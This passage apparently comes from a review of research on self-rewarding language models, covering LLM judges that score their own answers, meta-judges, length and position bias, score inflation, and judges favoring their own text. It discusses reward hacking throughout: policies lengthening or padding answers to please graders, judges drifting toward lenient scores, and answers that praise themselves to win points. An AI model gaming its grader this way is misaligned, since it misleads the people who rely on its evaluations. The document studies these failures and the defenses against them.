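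Yuan and colleagues' win rates are not corrected for length. Answers from GPT-4 Turbo, the opponent, average 2,049 characters. M1's answers were about half that length, and M3's were about a quarter longer. The grader's bias toward longer answers therefore counted against the model at the start of the run and in its favor at the end.

### The human check and the answer keys

Yuan and colleagues also ran a human evaluation on 50 randomly chosen instructions, comparing the answers of M1, M2 and M3 with those of the baseline trained only on the human-written examples. Three of the researchers voted on each pair without knowing which model had written which answer. Later models beat the baseline by larger margins, consistent with GPT-4's judgments.

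That vote is real evidence of improvement, and it is the only human rating of a policy's answers in either study, but it is limited. With 50 prompts, the sampling error on a win rate near one half is about 14 percentage points either way. Raters could also see how long each answer was, even with the names hidden, and *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* cites evidence that human raters, like GPT-4, favor longer responses. The vote therefore makes it less likely that M3's apparent improvement merely reflected a quirk of one language model, but it can't distinguish better answers from longer ones.

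Between M1 and M3, accuracy fell on seven of the nine benchmarks with answer keys that Yuan and colleagues ran, including all three in the table above, and barely changed on the other two. They describe the results as roughly stable, which understates falls of 1.7 to 5.8 points, but they fairly note that their training prompts had little to do with these tasks. Several of the benchmarks also score the probability of a given completion rather than an answer the model writes, and M3 still did slightly better on the math problems than the original Llama 2. The falls alone therefore don't show that the model was gaming its judge. But the win rate doubled without any measurable gain in knowledge or arithmetic, and GPT-4's judgments, broken down by topic, showed no improvement on mathematics and logical reasoning. Yuan and colleagues concluded that their method mainly helps a model use what it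 already knows.

Yuan and colleagues left reward hacking to later work. We can't tell from their results whether it occurred, because they report no average self-score for any round.

### Training the judge on its own judgments

In Yuan and colleagues' loop, the judge improves, if at all, only as a side effect. In the second study, *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues argued that a judge that did not improve would let progress stall or let the policy overfit the reward. So they trained the judge too, using the model as its own meta-judge. They used Llama 3 8B Instruct, which was much smaller than the first study's model and which Meta had already trained to follow instructions. After briefly training it on the first study's judging examples, they ran four rounds with 5,000 prompts each.

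For each prompt, the program picks the answer whose eleven judgments vary most in score, since that is where the judge's scoring is least certain. It then gives the meta-judge all 55 pairs of those judgments, one pair at a time, along with the prompt, the answer and the scoring instruction. For each pair, the meta-judge writes out its reasoning and names the more accurate judgment.

Language models often favor whichever option comes first, so the program shows the meta-judge each pair of judgments in both orders. It also gives less weight to wins from the position that wins more often. If judgments shown first win 60 percent of the time overall, a win counts 0.4 for a judgment shown first and 0.6 for one shown second. A judgment that wins in both orders scores 1.0. If the meta-judge picks whichever judgment comes first both times, each judgment scores 0.4 and the comparison is a draw.

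The program then converts the wins into ratings, as chess federations do for players. It looks for a rating $\varepsilon$ for each judgment that best fits the results under the rule

$$P(m \text{ beats } n) = \frac{e^{\varepsilon_m - \varepsilon_n}}{1 + e^{\varepsilon_m - \varepsilon_n}},$$

so a lead of one rating point means a 73 percent chance of winning. The judgment with the highest rating becomes the chosen one, the judgment with the lowest becomes the rejected one, and DPO trains on this pair alongside the ordinary pairs of answers. The meta-judge turned out to like long judgments, so the researchers also dropped pairs whose chosen judgment exceeded about 1,000 characters.

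This procedure never checks judgments against the truth. Because each judgment includes a score, training on judgments reinforces scores directly, which the basic loop never does. The procedure doesn't reward high scores in themselves, but if the meta-judge tends to choose generous judgments, DPO makes generous scores more likely, and the updated model then serves as the next round's meta-judge.

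### Scores rose on answers that had not changed

Wu and colleagues saw the meta-judge come to favor higher scores within two rounds. At first, when two judgments of the same answer gave different scores, it picked the higher-scoring one 63 percent of the time. That might not have been bias, because the harsher judgment can be the mistaken one. After one round of training, the rate was 98 percent. At that rate, the score determines the choice and the reasons stated in a judgment hardly matter.

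The average score the judge gave rose from 4.1 to above 4.7 after two rounds, closing two thirds of the gap to the maximum of 5. Wu and colleagues measured this on answers that the original Llama 3 had written to a fixed set of prompts, so the rise came from the judge becoming more lenient, not from the policy improving. This is the clearest case of score inflation in either study, and the best controlled, because only the judge varied.

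A position bias grew at the same time. The study's measure of how often the first-placed judgment won rose from 44 to 68 percent overall, and from 48 to 88 percent when the two judgments gave the same score. Presenting each pair in both orders turns many of those cases into draws, which don't distort the ratings but add no information to them. When the scores differ, a meta-judge in this state picks the judgment with the higher score, and when they match, it mostly picks the first, so its choices provide little further training signal.

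Wu and colleagues stopped training the judge after the second round and trained on only pairs of answers in rounds three and four. They write that the position bias hindered further improvement in the third round, and that the drift toward high scores sped up saturation and made the judge less able to tell answers apart.

The reported numbers show less damage to the ranking than that admission suggests. In one test, the judge picked the best and worst of seven answers by the original model, and GPT-4 then judged the same pair. Counting ties as half, the two agreed 61.7 percent of the time before the first round, 61.6 percent after the second and 64.5 percent after the fourth. So the judge could inflate its scores by more than half a point and still rank answers about as well as before, as one would expect if most of the leniency applied equally to all of them. It helped that the judge began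 to award scores such as 4.75 and 4.9, which left some room for distinctions near the top, although the instruction called for whole points.

The same numbers weaken the case for the meta-judge. Wu and colleagues also ran a comparison version without judge training, which is Yuan and colleagues' loop plus a control on length. Its judge was clearly worse after the first two rounds, at about 55 percent agreement, but reached 64.4 percent by the fourth. The meta-rewarded judge's agreement with human rankings rose to 66.6 percent after the second round, then slipped to 63.0 percent, about where it had started. Wu and colleagues suspect that the judge had adapted to the model's own writing and away from human writing. That test used only 190 prompts, so some of the movement is surely noise.

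### Keeping the answers short

Wu and colleagues knew from the earlier study that answers might grow with every round, so they changed how the program picks its pairs. Let $S_{\max}$ and $S_{\min}$ be the highest and lowest average scores among the answers to one prompt. A setting $\rho$ between 0 and 1 defines two bands:

$$\text{top band: } S_{\max} - \rho\,(S_{\max}-S_{\min}) \text{ or higher}, \qquad \text{bottom band: } S_{\min} + \rho\,(S_{\max}-S_{\min}) \text{ or lower}.$$

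The program treats the answers within a band as equally good. It chooses the shortest answer in the top band and rejects the longest one in the bottom band. With $\rho = 0$, the bands contain only the highest and lowest scores, which is the original rule.

Suppose seven answers have these invented scores and lengths:

| Answer | Average score | Characters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8 | 2,600 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1,900 |
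| 3 | 4.1 | 1,300 |
| 4 | 3.8 | 1,700 |
| 5 | 3.5 | 2,400 |
| 6 | 3.2 | 1,500 |
| 7 | 2.8 | 900 |

The original rule chooses answer 1 and rejects answer 7, so DPO trains on a chosen answer that is 1,700 characters longer than the rejected one. With $\rho = 0.4$, the top band starts at 4.0 and the bottom band ends at 3.6. The rule then chooses answer 3 and rejects answer 5, and the chosen answer is 1,100 characters shorter than the rejected one.

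However, the rule weakens the signal about quality, because the difference in score between the two answers falls from 2.0 points to 0.6. The rule guarantees a difference of only $1-2\rho$ times the full range, which is a fifth of the range at $\rho = 0.4$, so noise in the scores can more easily rank the worse answer higher. The rule also misses some padding. In the earlier example about stale bread, $\rho = 0.4$ would put the lower edge of the top band at 3.73. The short, correct answer A scored 3.67, so the padded answer B would still win.

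Wu and colleagues tested the rule by repeating the fourth round of the comparison version with different settings, starting from the same third-round model each time.

| Setting in round four | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\rho = 0$ | 34.68% | 36.11% | 2,063 |
| $\rho = 0.1$ | 35.49% | 35.37% | 2,005 |
| $\rho = 0.3$ | 35.83% | 31.95% | 1,806 |
| Drop answers above 2,500 characters | 32.90% | 33.33% | 1,982 |

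As $\rho$ increased from 0 to 0.3, the raw win rate fell by about four points, while the corrected win rate rose by one point. A team that tracked only the raw win rate would have turned the rule off. Just filtering out long answers lowered both win rates.

The researchers report only lengths for the full method. Answers averaged 2,064 characters after the third round. One more round raised the average to 2,212 with the length rule off and to 2,127 at $\rho = 0.3$, but lowered it to 2,003 at $\rho = 0.4$. The researchers had set $\rho$ to 0 in the first round, with a cap of 2,500 characters on chosen answers, then to 0.32 for two rounds and finally to 0.4. Average length stayed near 2,000 characters throughout, partly because they kept tightening the rule.

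The comparison version ran with $\rho = 0$ for three rounds, yet its answers hardly grew, from 1,943 to 1,967 characters. The length cap may have helped limit the growth. The starting length probably mattered too, since Llama 3 already wrote nearly as much as GPT-4 Turbo, while Yuan and colleagues' M1 wrote about half as much. The large growth in the first study may be due as much to an unusually terse starting model as to self-judging.

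Later loops have kept some defense of this kind. *SERL* (2025) multiplies the credit for a win by the ratio of the loser's length to the winner's. In *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (2025), the self-graded model hit its length limit sooner than the baseline, but its score on difficult medical questions kept rising afterward, which suggests that longer answers are sometimes better.

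### How far to trust the 39.4 percent

The headline result of *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* is a rise in the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 22.9 to 39.4 percent.

| Stage | Comparison version | Meta-rewarding | Answer length, meta-rewarding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 3 | 22.92% | 22.92% | 1,899 |
| After training on judging examples | 25.47% | 25.47% | 1,943 |
| Round 1 | 26.93% | 27.85% | 1,949 |
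| Round 2 | 30.38% | 32.66% | 2,001 |
| Round 3 | 34.87% | 35.45% | 2,064 |
| Round 4 | 35.49% | 39.44% | 2,003 |

This is stronger evidence of improvement than the first study offered, because length barely changed and the metric corrects for it. About 14 of the 16.5 points came from the loop, and the rest came before it. Most of the gain appears even without the meta-judge. The version with the meta-judge led the version without it by less than one point after round three and by four points after round four, two rounds after judge training had ended. The two versions used different length settings from the second round on, so the meta-judge may not account for all of that difference. On Arena-Hard, a set of harder questions, the final scores were 29.1 percent with the meta-judge and 27.3 percent without it, with a margin of error of about two points each.

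GPT-4 graded all of these benchmarks. Correcting for length removes one way a policy might score well without helping the user, but others remain. Dubois and colleagues mention that lists also sway automatic graders. A model trained on its own judgments could learn to use such features, and a grader with the same biases would score the change as an improvement. Wu and colleagues collected no human ratings of the answers, and the version they published in late 2025 has the same four rounds and the same figures. A judge may also favor text because it wrote it, a separate bias that neither study isolated.

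Both runs were also short, and win rates that rise for two or four rounds can't show whether a method works or just hasn't failed yet. In the theoretical example with clumsy and convincing errors, anyone who stopped while accuracy was still climbing would have reported steady improvement.

### An outside reward model did worse

A separate judge is one alternative to a self-judge that inflates its scores. Wu and colleagues tried this for a single round, using Starling-RM-34B, a reward model with about four times as many parameters as the policy, to select the pairs of answers. The length-controlled win rate fell slightly, from 25.47 to 24.63 percent, whereas it rose to 27.85 percent with the model's own judgments.

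Wu and colleagues suggest that Starling's preference for long answers may be to blame. This is plausible, because Zhu, Frick and colleagues trained the reward model on GPT-4's preferences and warn in its documentation, *Starling-RM-34B*, that it probably shares GPT-4's preference for longer responses and certain formats. If length was the cause, the answers should have grown longer and the raw win rate should have fallen less than the length-corrected one. Wu and colleagues report neither the answer length nor the raw win rate for this run, so the explanation can't be confirmed.

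The result shows that using a judge with frozen weights separate from the policy's does not guarantee a better training signal, because the judge can still have a bias that training will exploit. One round with one reward model doesn't support a broader conclusion, especially as the same study contains a counterexample. SPPO, another iterative method that started from the same Llama 3 model, used an external reward model trained on a large set of human and GPT-4 data. It reached a length-controlled win rate of 38.77 percent, less than a point below the best meta-rewarding result.

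## Later runs that change how the loop selects its training data

Both 2024 runs stopped while their win rates were still rising. Four later studies reran the loop, mostly on smaller models, and their results ranged from steady gains to severe decline. The earliest, *CREAM* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024), ran one model for five rounds. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) ran two versions of Mistral 7B for three rounds. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) ran five models for four rounds each. These three teams blamed the preference pairs and changed how the program picks or weights them. The fourth study, *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), also tracked the judge's reliability.

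Without any of the proposed changes, the loop produced these results, in percent:

| Study | Model | Measure | Before the loop | After each round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Wang and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Length-controlled win rate, graded by GPT-4o | 8.7 | 13.3, 17.0, 17.5, 19.9 |
| Zhou, Guo and colleagues | Mistral 7B | Length-controlled win rate, graded by GPT-4 | 10.7 | 12.6, 11.4, 10.7 |
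| Zhou, Guo and colleagues | Mistral 7B Instruct | Length-controlled win rate, graded by GPT-4 | 23.5 | 26.7, 24.8, 24.0 |
| Wang, He and colleagues | Llama 3 | Accuracy on five benchmarks with answer keys | 80.2 | 81.0, 80.7, 79.3, 75.6, 68.6 |
| Wang, He and colleagues | Llama 2 | Accuracy on the same benchmarks | 49.4 | 48.0, 40.1 |
| Zhu, Jiang and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B | Answer quality on safety prompts, graded by GPT-5 | 88.6 | 45.4 after round 3 |
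| Zhu, Jiang and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Answer quality on safety prompts, graded by GPT-5 | 89.9 | 92.2 after round 3 |

Weaker models tended to do worse, but the training recipe matters too. A Mistral 7B model showed no net gain when Zhou, Guo and colleagues trained it, but its win rate doubled, from 12.7 to 25.5 percent, when Wang, Wang and colleagues did.

The Mistral 7B Instruct run is the clearest case of length drift. Its answers grew from 1,549 to 2,871 characters and its raw win rate rose from 16.1 to 28.4 percent, while its length-controlled win rate ended half a percentage point above where it started. Zhou, Guo and colleagues call the rise in the raw rate a possible "false improvement". They don't report the scores the model gave its own answers, so we can't tell whether those scores also rose as the answers got longer.

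The accuracy losses in *CREAM* are real, because the benchmarks have answer keys, but they don't show that the policy was exploiting a judge. Wang, He and colleagues thought models of this size were too weak to write useful judgments, so their main runs used DPO's *implicit reward*, which is how much more likely the current model is to produce an answer than the starting model was. When they did try written judgments, performance fell from the first round. Self-training can also fail for reasons that have little to do with the judge. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026) reports runs that peak and then drop within a training campaign, under both GRPO and REINFORCE, a simpler reinforcement-learning algorithm.

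### When chosen and rejected answers grow alike

Wang, Wang and colleagues blame a loss of contrast between the chosen and rejected answers. The program pairs the best and worst of seven answers from the same model. As the model improves, its worst answers improve too, and reinforcement learning tends to make a model's answers less varied. GPT-4o-mini scored the pairs from the Llama 3.1 8B run, and the gap between chosen and rejected answers shrank ninefold over the four rounds.

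The effect on training follows from the DPO update. For a chosen answer $c$ and a rejected answer $r$, the weights move in the direction

$$\beta\,(1-\sigma(\hat r))\,\big[\nabla \log p(c) - \nabla \log p(r)\big],$$

where $\hat r$ is $\beta$ times the difference $g(c)-g(r)$ in the DPO loss. If the two answers are near paraphrases, the two gradients in the bracket point almost the same way and mostly cancel. Wang, Wang and colleagues prove that the bracket is no larger than a constant times the distance between the model's internal representations of the two answers. The constant depends on the pair, though, so the update is sure to vanish only if the constant stays bounded as the answers converge. The proof also treats text as if it could vary continuously.

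A smaller gap also makes the labels noisier. Suppose the true gap is 1.8 points and the random error in the judge's comparison has a standard deviation of 1 point. The judge then reverses about 4 percent of pairs. If the gap shrinks to 0.2 points, it reverses about 42 percent, and DPO trains on the reversed pairs as strongly as on the others.

Still, "collapse", the word Wang, Wang and colleagues use, is too strong for their own baseline. It gained 2.4 points in its last round.

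### Rejected answers from the past, chosen answers from the future

Their remedy takes the two halves of each pair from different stages of training. Each round has these steps:

1. The current model and the original model each write seven answers to a prompt, and the current model scores all fourteen.
2. The current model's highest-scoring answer becomes the chosen one. The lowest-scoring of the fourteen becomes the rejected one, and as training goes on this will usually come from the original model.
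3. DPO on these pairs produces a temporary "future" model.
4. The future model writes seven more answers, and the current model scores them. If the best of these beats the chosen answer, it takes its place.
5. The program discards the future model and trains the current model on the revised pairs.

Each round of this method trains two models, so the researchers compared two rounds of it with four rounds of the plain loop. On Llama 3.1 8B, the method reached a length-controlled win rate of 27.9 percent, compared with 19.9 percent for the plain loop. Using only the past model for four rounds gave 25.7 percent, so most of the gain comes from the older rejected answers. The researchers did not test the future model alone, so its separate contribution is unclear. The advantage over the plain loop was largest on Qwen2.5 7B, at about 12 points, and was only 3 points on Llama 3.1 70B.

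The added contrast within a pair may come from length rather than quality. The original model's answers averaged 1,324 characters on AlpacaEval, and answers after one round of the new method averaged 1,820. A pair that sets a new answer against an old one will often set a long answer against a short one, and DPO can teach the model to write longer answers as easily as better ones. The future model adds to the risk because it has already trained on the current judge's preferences when that judge picks its best answer, so any quirk in the judge can affect the pair twice.

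Tests with an outside judge suggest this concern is real. Wang, Wang and colleagues replaced the self-judge with AutoJ, a judge model that comes in two sizes.

| Judge during training | Length-controlled win rate, rounds 1 and 2 | Raw win rate, rounds 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 20.5%, 27.9% | 19.1%, 29.4% |
| AutoJ-6B | 22.7%, 22.3% | 24.5%, 28.6% |
| AutoJ-13B | 26.6%, 19.9% | 31.3%, 35.4% |

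The researchers conclude that self-judging may have no advantage over a stronger judge. The stronger judge, AutoJ-13B, gave the best raw win rate and the best Arena-Hard score. But in its second round the raw rate rose by four points while the corrected rate fell by almost seven, whereas both rates rose with the self-judge. Longer answers probably caused the drop, although the researchers don't report lengths for these runs.

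Some of the self-judged improvement also appears on tests with answer keys. Accuracy on grade-school math rose from 53.0 to 56.3 percent, and on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 50.5 to 54.4. The plain loop reached 55.0 on math and 51.8 on TruthfulQA. These small gains are evidence against the idea that the method only taught the model to please graders. The study didn't compare self-scores with correctness, so it can't rule out some hacking alongside the improvement.

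### Softening labels when rankings change between rounds

Wang, He and colleagues identify overconfidence as the fault in self-rewarding loops. If two answers are about equally good, DPO still treats one as the winner, and the next round builds on that arbitrary choice. A panel of outside reward models would differ in how they rank such pairs, but the loop has no panel, so *CREAM* uses the previous round's model as a second judge.

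Both models rank the same five answers to each prompt. With five answers there are ten pairs, and if the two rankings put eight of them in the same order, the agreement is 0.8. (Kendall's $\tau$, the statistic in the paper, is the share of pairs in agreement minus the share in disagreement, here 0.6.) The program averages the agreement over all prompts to get a single number $C$, and trains on

$$C \cdot \text{loss}(c \text{ beats } r) + (1-C)\cdot \text{loss}(r \text{ beats } c).$$

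With $C = 0.8$, this loss is lowest when the model gives the chosen answer an 80 percent chance of beating the rejected one. Above 80 percent, the update lowers that probability, whereas plain DPO keeps raising it. Because $C$ is an average, the method softens every label in the round equally rather than singling out doubtful pairs.

This change kept the loop from collapsing. Llama 3 reached 83.4 percent accuracy after two rounds and was still at 82.7 percent after five, while the plain loop had fallen to 68.6 percent by then. Llama 2 finished its two rounds at 50.5 percent, compared with 40.1 percent in the plain loop.

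It is less clear that the improvement came from measuring agreement. Wang, He and colleagues also tried a constant $C$, tuned by hand. On Llama 2 this reached 50.0 percent, so softening the labels by a fixed amount accounted for nearly all of the recovery. On Llama 3 the measured value did help, reaching 83.4 percent against 81.3 for the constant.

In the first round on Llama 3, the measured agreement was only 0.39, and at that value the loss slightly favors the answer that the model ranked last. The formula for that round may explain the low figure. Because there is no earlier implicit reward to compare with, the program compares a ranking by $\log p_1 - \log p_0$ with a ranking by $\log p_0$, where $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the probabilities under the original and the fine-tuned model. Subtracting $\log p_0$ tends to put the two rankings in opposite orders. Accuracy still rose by 1.5 points,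 which is hard to attribute to learning from reliable pairs.

### Two reward signals in one model

Zhou, Guo and colleagues compared a model's written judgments with the implicit reward from the same weights at the same time. In a plain self-rewarding run on Mistral 7B, the two disagreed on about half of all pairs in every round, as they would by chance. They disagreed almost as often on pairs the model had just trained on, where the implicit reward should roughly match the labels, so the written judgments apparently conflicted with the labels the same judge had given one round earlier.

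A likely reason is that the judge was inaccurate. On RewardBench, a set of answer pairs with known preferences, Mistral 7B's written judgments were correct about 50 percent of the time, and the Instruct version's were correct about 60 percent of the time.

The proposed method trains the two signals to agree. For each pair of answers, the program computes two probabilities that the first is better, one from the implicit reward and one from the judge. The judge's probability is averaged over four versions of the judging prompt. If either signal is more than 70 percent confident, an extra loss pulls the other toward it. A further term rewards confidence, since otherwise the signals could agree by both giving 50 percent. DPO then trains only on pairs where both signals prefer the same answer. In later rounds, the program also subtracts a length penalty from the judge's preference.

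After three rounds, the length-controlled win rate was 24.9 percent on Mistral 7B and 35.0 percent on the Instruct version, compared with 10.7 and 24.0 percent for the plain loop. The Instruct version's answers reached 2,161 characters, 710 fewer than under the plain loop. Mistral 7B's answers still roughly doubled in length, from 953 to 1,941 characters.

The ablation covers only the third round on Mistral 7B, and each run started from a model already trained with the full method. Removing the consistency loss lowered the score by 2.2 points, and removing the DPO step on the agreed pairs lowered it by 2.5. The round still gained about four points without the DPO step. The researchers' explanation is that the consistency loss also trains the implicit reward, which is part of what DPO does. Because the earlier rounds used both parts, the ablation doesn't show how much each contributed over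 the whole run. Accuracy on general knowledge and math hardly changed under any method, which the researchers attribute to a small learning rate and unrelated training prompts.

### Errors that agreement cannot catch

Checking one signal against another works when they make different mistakes. Suppose two signals are each right on 70 percent of pairs and their errors are independent. Both are right on 49 percent of pairs and both are wrong on 9 percent, so 84 percent of the labels they agree on are correct. If their errors are identical, they agree on every pair, and only 70 percent of the labels are correct.

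Zhou, Guo and colleagues' data fall somewhere in between. On RewardBench, labels that both signals agreed on were more accurate on average than labels from either signal alone. On the Instruct version, the accuracy of these agreed labels rose from round to round with consistency training and fell without it.

But an error that the model makes every time passes both checks. In the bread example, a judge biased toward padding ranks the padded answer B above the equally correct A, as it did in the previous round, so *CREAM* detects no disagreement. Training on that pair makes B likelier relative to the reference, so the implicit reward also comes to assign B the higher score. Consistency training can spread such an error. If the implicit reward favors B with 90 percent confidence and the judge is undecided at 55 percent, the extra loss trains the judge to favor B.

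Figures from *CREAM* suggest that many errors are of this repeated kind. By the second round, successive Llama 3 models ranked 92 percent of pairs the same way, but in tests against known preferences the rankings were right at most 70 percent of the time. The two figures come from different sets of answers. If both figures held for the same pairs, at least 22 of every 30 errors would appear in both rankings, and comparing the rankings would not reveal them. High agreement may also mean only that the model barely changed during the round.

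### What happened to the judge when the policy failed

Researchers can tell whether repeated errors are growing only by comparing the judge with an outside standard during training. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues did this by having GPT-5 grade the policy's answers and check the self-judge's verdicts on them. This is closer to a test for hacking than a benchmark score is, although GPT-5 has its own biases.

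In the Llama 3.2 3B run, answer quality fell from 88.6 to 45.4 percent over three rounds, and the judge's agreement with GPT-5 fell from 71.8 to 44.4 percent. If verdicts are pass or fail, a judge that accepted every answer would agree with GPT-5 only on the good answers, which made up 45.4 percent at the end. The observed agreement is close to that, so the judge may have been accepting nearly everything by then. But other mixtures of wrong acceptances and wrong rejections would produce the same agreement, and only the false-positive rate could distinguish these cases.

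The other three models improved, but for at least one of them, a slightly less accurate judge would have erased most of the gain. The researchers took Llama 3.1 8B, whose judge agreed with GPT-5 on 84.8 percent of verdicts, and flipped some of its correct verdicts before training. Flipping 5 percent of them cut the three-round gain from 2.3 points to 0.3. Flipping 15 percent turned it into a loss of 13.3 points. A control with a frozen judge avoided most of that loss. Correcting wrong verdicts instead raised answer quality to 95.6 percent. These thresholds don't transfer to other tasks. About 90 percent of this model's answers were good to begin with, so a judge that accepted everything would have agreed with GPT-5 more often than the real one did, but it would have given DPO nothing to learn from.

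Zhu, Jiang and colleagues also ran *CREAM*'s method on the prompts where the self-judge disagreed most with GPT-5 about the answers. Answer quality still collapsed as it had in the plain loop, even though the method compares rankings between rounds.

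## Self-favoring scores and self-praising answers

Agreement checks like these miss a bias that recurs in every round, and a judge's preference for its own text could be such a bias. People use "self-flattery" both for this preference and for an answer that praises itself to win points, but the two need different remedies. *Self-preference* is a fault in the judge, which scores its own text above equally good text by others. An answer's self-praise can work on any judge that accepts its claims without checking them, even if the judge and writer don't share weights.

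### Preference measured on summaries

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, asked whether models prefer their own text because they recognize it. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B summarize 1,000 news articles from each of two datasets, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail, which also include human-written summaries. They then showed each model its own summary next to one by another model or a person, with no names attached, and asked either which was better or which one it had written. They asked every question with the summaries in both orders and averaged the probabilities the model gave to each option. The averaging was needed because swapping the order reversed GPT-4's preference on 25 percent of pairs, GPT-3.5's on 58 percent and Llama 2's on 89 percent.

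GPT-4 recognized its own summaries with 73.5 percent accuracy. All three models favored their own summaries, most strongly against the human ones. This bias can be detected without human ratings. If neither model is biased and GPT-4 gives its own summaries a 60 percent chance of being better than GPT-3.5's, GPT-3.5 should give its own summaries 40 percent. The two figures added up to more than 100 percent for each pair of models, so at least one judge in each pair favored its own text. Models may favor their own summaries because they recognize them, but a model's idea of a good summary may also shape both what it writes and what it rewards.

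Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognize their own summaries. Training on 500 articles raised accuracy above 90 percent, and across the fine-tuned models, self-preference rose roughly linearly with self-recognition. They also trained control models on unrelated tasks, such as comparing length or counting vowels, which followed the same trend. The researchers take this as evidence that the fine-tuning procedure did not create the link, though they say that a correlation cannot prove a cause. Fine-tuning also made the models more confident in their pairwise choices, which could explain the correlation by pushing both measures away from 50 percent together.

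The researchers tested this more directly by labeling each summary with its author and then swapping the labels. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to favoring the summary falsely marked as their own. This happened on XSUM but not clearly on CNN/DailyMail, and Llama 2 showed no clear effect.

### When the judge's own answer is better

A strong model may be right to prefer its own work, but summaries have no answer key to check this against. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) therefore used math problems (MATH500), multiple-choice knowledge questions (MMLU) and short programs that they could run against tests (MBPP+). Eleven judge models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families each compared their own answers with answers from the same seven other models. To separate justified from harmful self-preference, the researchers looked at questions where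 exactly one of the two answers was correct.

Most of the strong models' self-preference was justified. When Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answer on these math problems, it was right about 97 percent of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own in 86 percent of cases, and in 73 percent on the knowledge questions. Stronger models gave fewer wrong answers but tended to choose a larger share of them over correct ones, most clearly on these two benchmarks.

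A high share of justified self-preference may only show that the model writes good answers. Suppose that exactly one answer is correct on each of 100 questions, and that the judge's own answer is correct on 95. A judge that always picks its own answer will be right 95 percent of the time, but it will also pick its own answer on all five questions where that answer is wrong.

Even the 86 percent doesn't prove favoritism, because a model that got a problem wrong is often badly placed to judge anyone's solution to it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added a control for this. They took questions on which the judge's own answer was wrong or worse than a reference answer. They then replaced it with another model's wrong or worse answer to the same question and measured how often the judge voted for that one. If $s(x, a, r)$ is the probability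 that the judge votes for answer $a$ over the reference $r$ on question $x$, self-preference is the difference

$$s(x, a_{\text{own}}, r) - s(x, a_{\text{other}}, r),$$

averaged over the questions. They reran four earlier studies this way, including the two above, for a total of 37,448 comparisons. Some of the results, in percent:

| Judge and task | Vote for its own worse answer | Excess over another model's worse answer |
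|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, CNN/DailyMail summaries | 49.2 | −17.8 |
| GPT-4, XSUM summaries | 47.2 | −22.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, MATH500 | 30.6 | −5.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, MATH500 | 54.1 | 20.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, MMLU | 62.0 | 19.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, MMLU | 65.4 | 23.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B, AlpacaEval | 43.5 | 22.9 |

On average, the control accounted for 89.6 percent of the measured self-preference, and the results of half the experiments were no longer statistically significant. On the summaries, GPT-4 was less likely to vote for its own inferior summary than for another model's. That result is based on 59 and 104 summaries that GPT-5 had rated as worse, so it does not settle whether the 2024 finding holds.

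Much of the 89.6 percent drop comes from no longer counting chance votes as bias. A judge that picks at random votes for its own worse answer half the time, which the raw measure counts as 50 percent self-preference and the controlled measure counts as zero. The remaining excess is substantial for some of the larger models. On AlpacaEval instructions, the excess for Qwen2.5 models was about zero at 0.5 billion parameters, 4.9 points at 7 billion and 11.9 points at 32 billion. The math figure for the 72-billion model comes from only 20 questions.

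A judge might also favor its own wrong answer because it solves the problem again and makes the same mistake, without recognizing the answer as its own. Roytburg and colleagues checked this by using only substitutes that gave the same wrong answer as the judge. The results were noisier but consistent with the main ones, so repeated mistakes probably don't explain all of the remaining excess.

The two studies differ on whether it helps for the judge to reason before giving its verdict. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that reasoning reduced harmful self-preference on both math and knowledge questions, and that models trained for long reasoning had the lowest rates. Roytburg and colleagues found mixed effects with the control in place, and the Qwen models' excess self-preference tended to increase. Both findings can be true, because reasoning may help a judge find errors in any answer while it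 still gives some extra credit to its own text.

In a training loop, how often the judge is wrong matters more than why. If Qwen2.5-72B picks its own wrong answer over a right one, the resulting preference pair is just as wrong whether the model favored its own work or couldn't solve the problem. The control shows how much of the error comes from the judge having written the answer, and a judge from another model family might remove that part.

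### Preferences that can change the ranking

These studies compare a model's text with text by other authors. In the basic self-rewarding loop, all the candidates come from one model, so a fixed bonus for its own style cancels like any other uniform leniency. To see what remains, split the judge's score for an answer $a$ into three parts:

$$\text{score}(a) = q(a) + b + \lambda\,\ell(a).$$

Here $q(a)$ is the answer's quality and $b$ is a fixed bonus for the model's own text. The term $\ell(a)$ measures how typical the answer is of the model's writing, for example by the average log-probability of its tokens (the word pieces a model reads and writes), and $\lambda$ is the weight the judge gives to that. For two answers by the same model, the difference in score is

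$$[q(a_1) - q(a_2)] + \lambda\,[\ell(a_1) - \ell(a_2)].$$

Only the preference for typical text remains, and it can reverse a ranking. Suppose one explanation has a quality of 4.2 and an average log-probability of −1.1, and a more conventional one has 4.0 and −0.6. With $\lambda = 1$, they score 3.1 and 3.4 before the bonus, so the more conventional explanation wins even though it is slightly worse.

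There is some reason to expect a positive $\lambda$. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025), a paper on the pitfalls of automatic evaluation, describes language-model judges as effectively equating quality with per-token likelihood. If that holds within a single model's samples, the loop resembles the sharpening described in the theory. Training makes the conventional answer more probable, and a live judge would favor it even more in the next round. This would probably reduce variety and entrench errors the model already tends to make. But we can't estimate the size of $\lambda$ from the measurements above, because in all of them one of the two texts came from another author.

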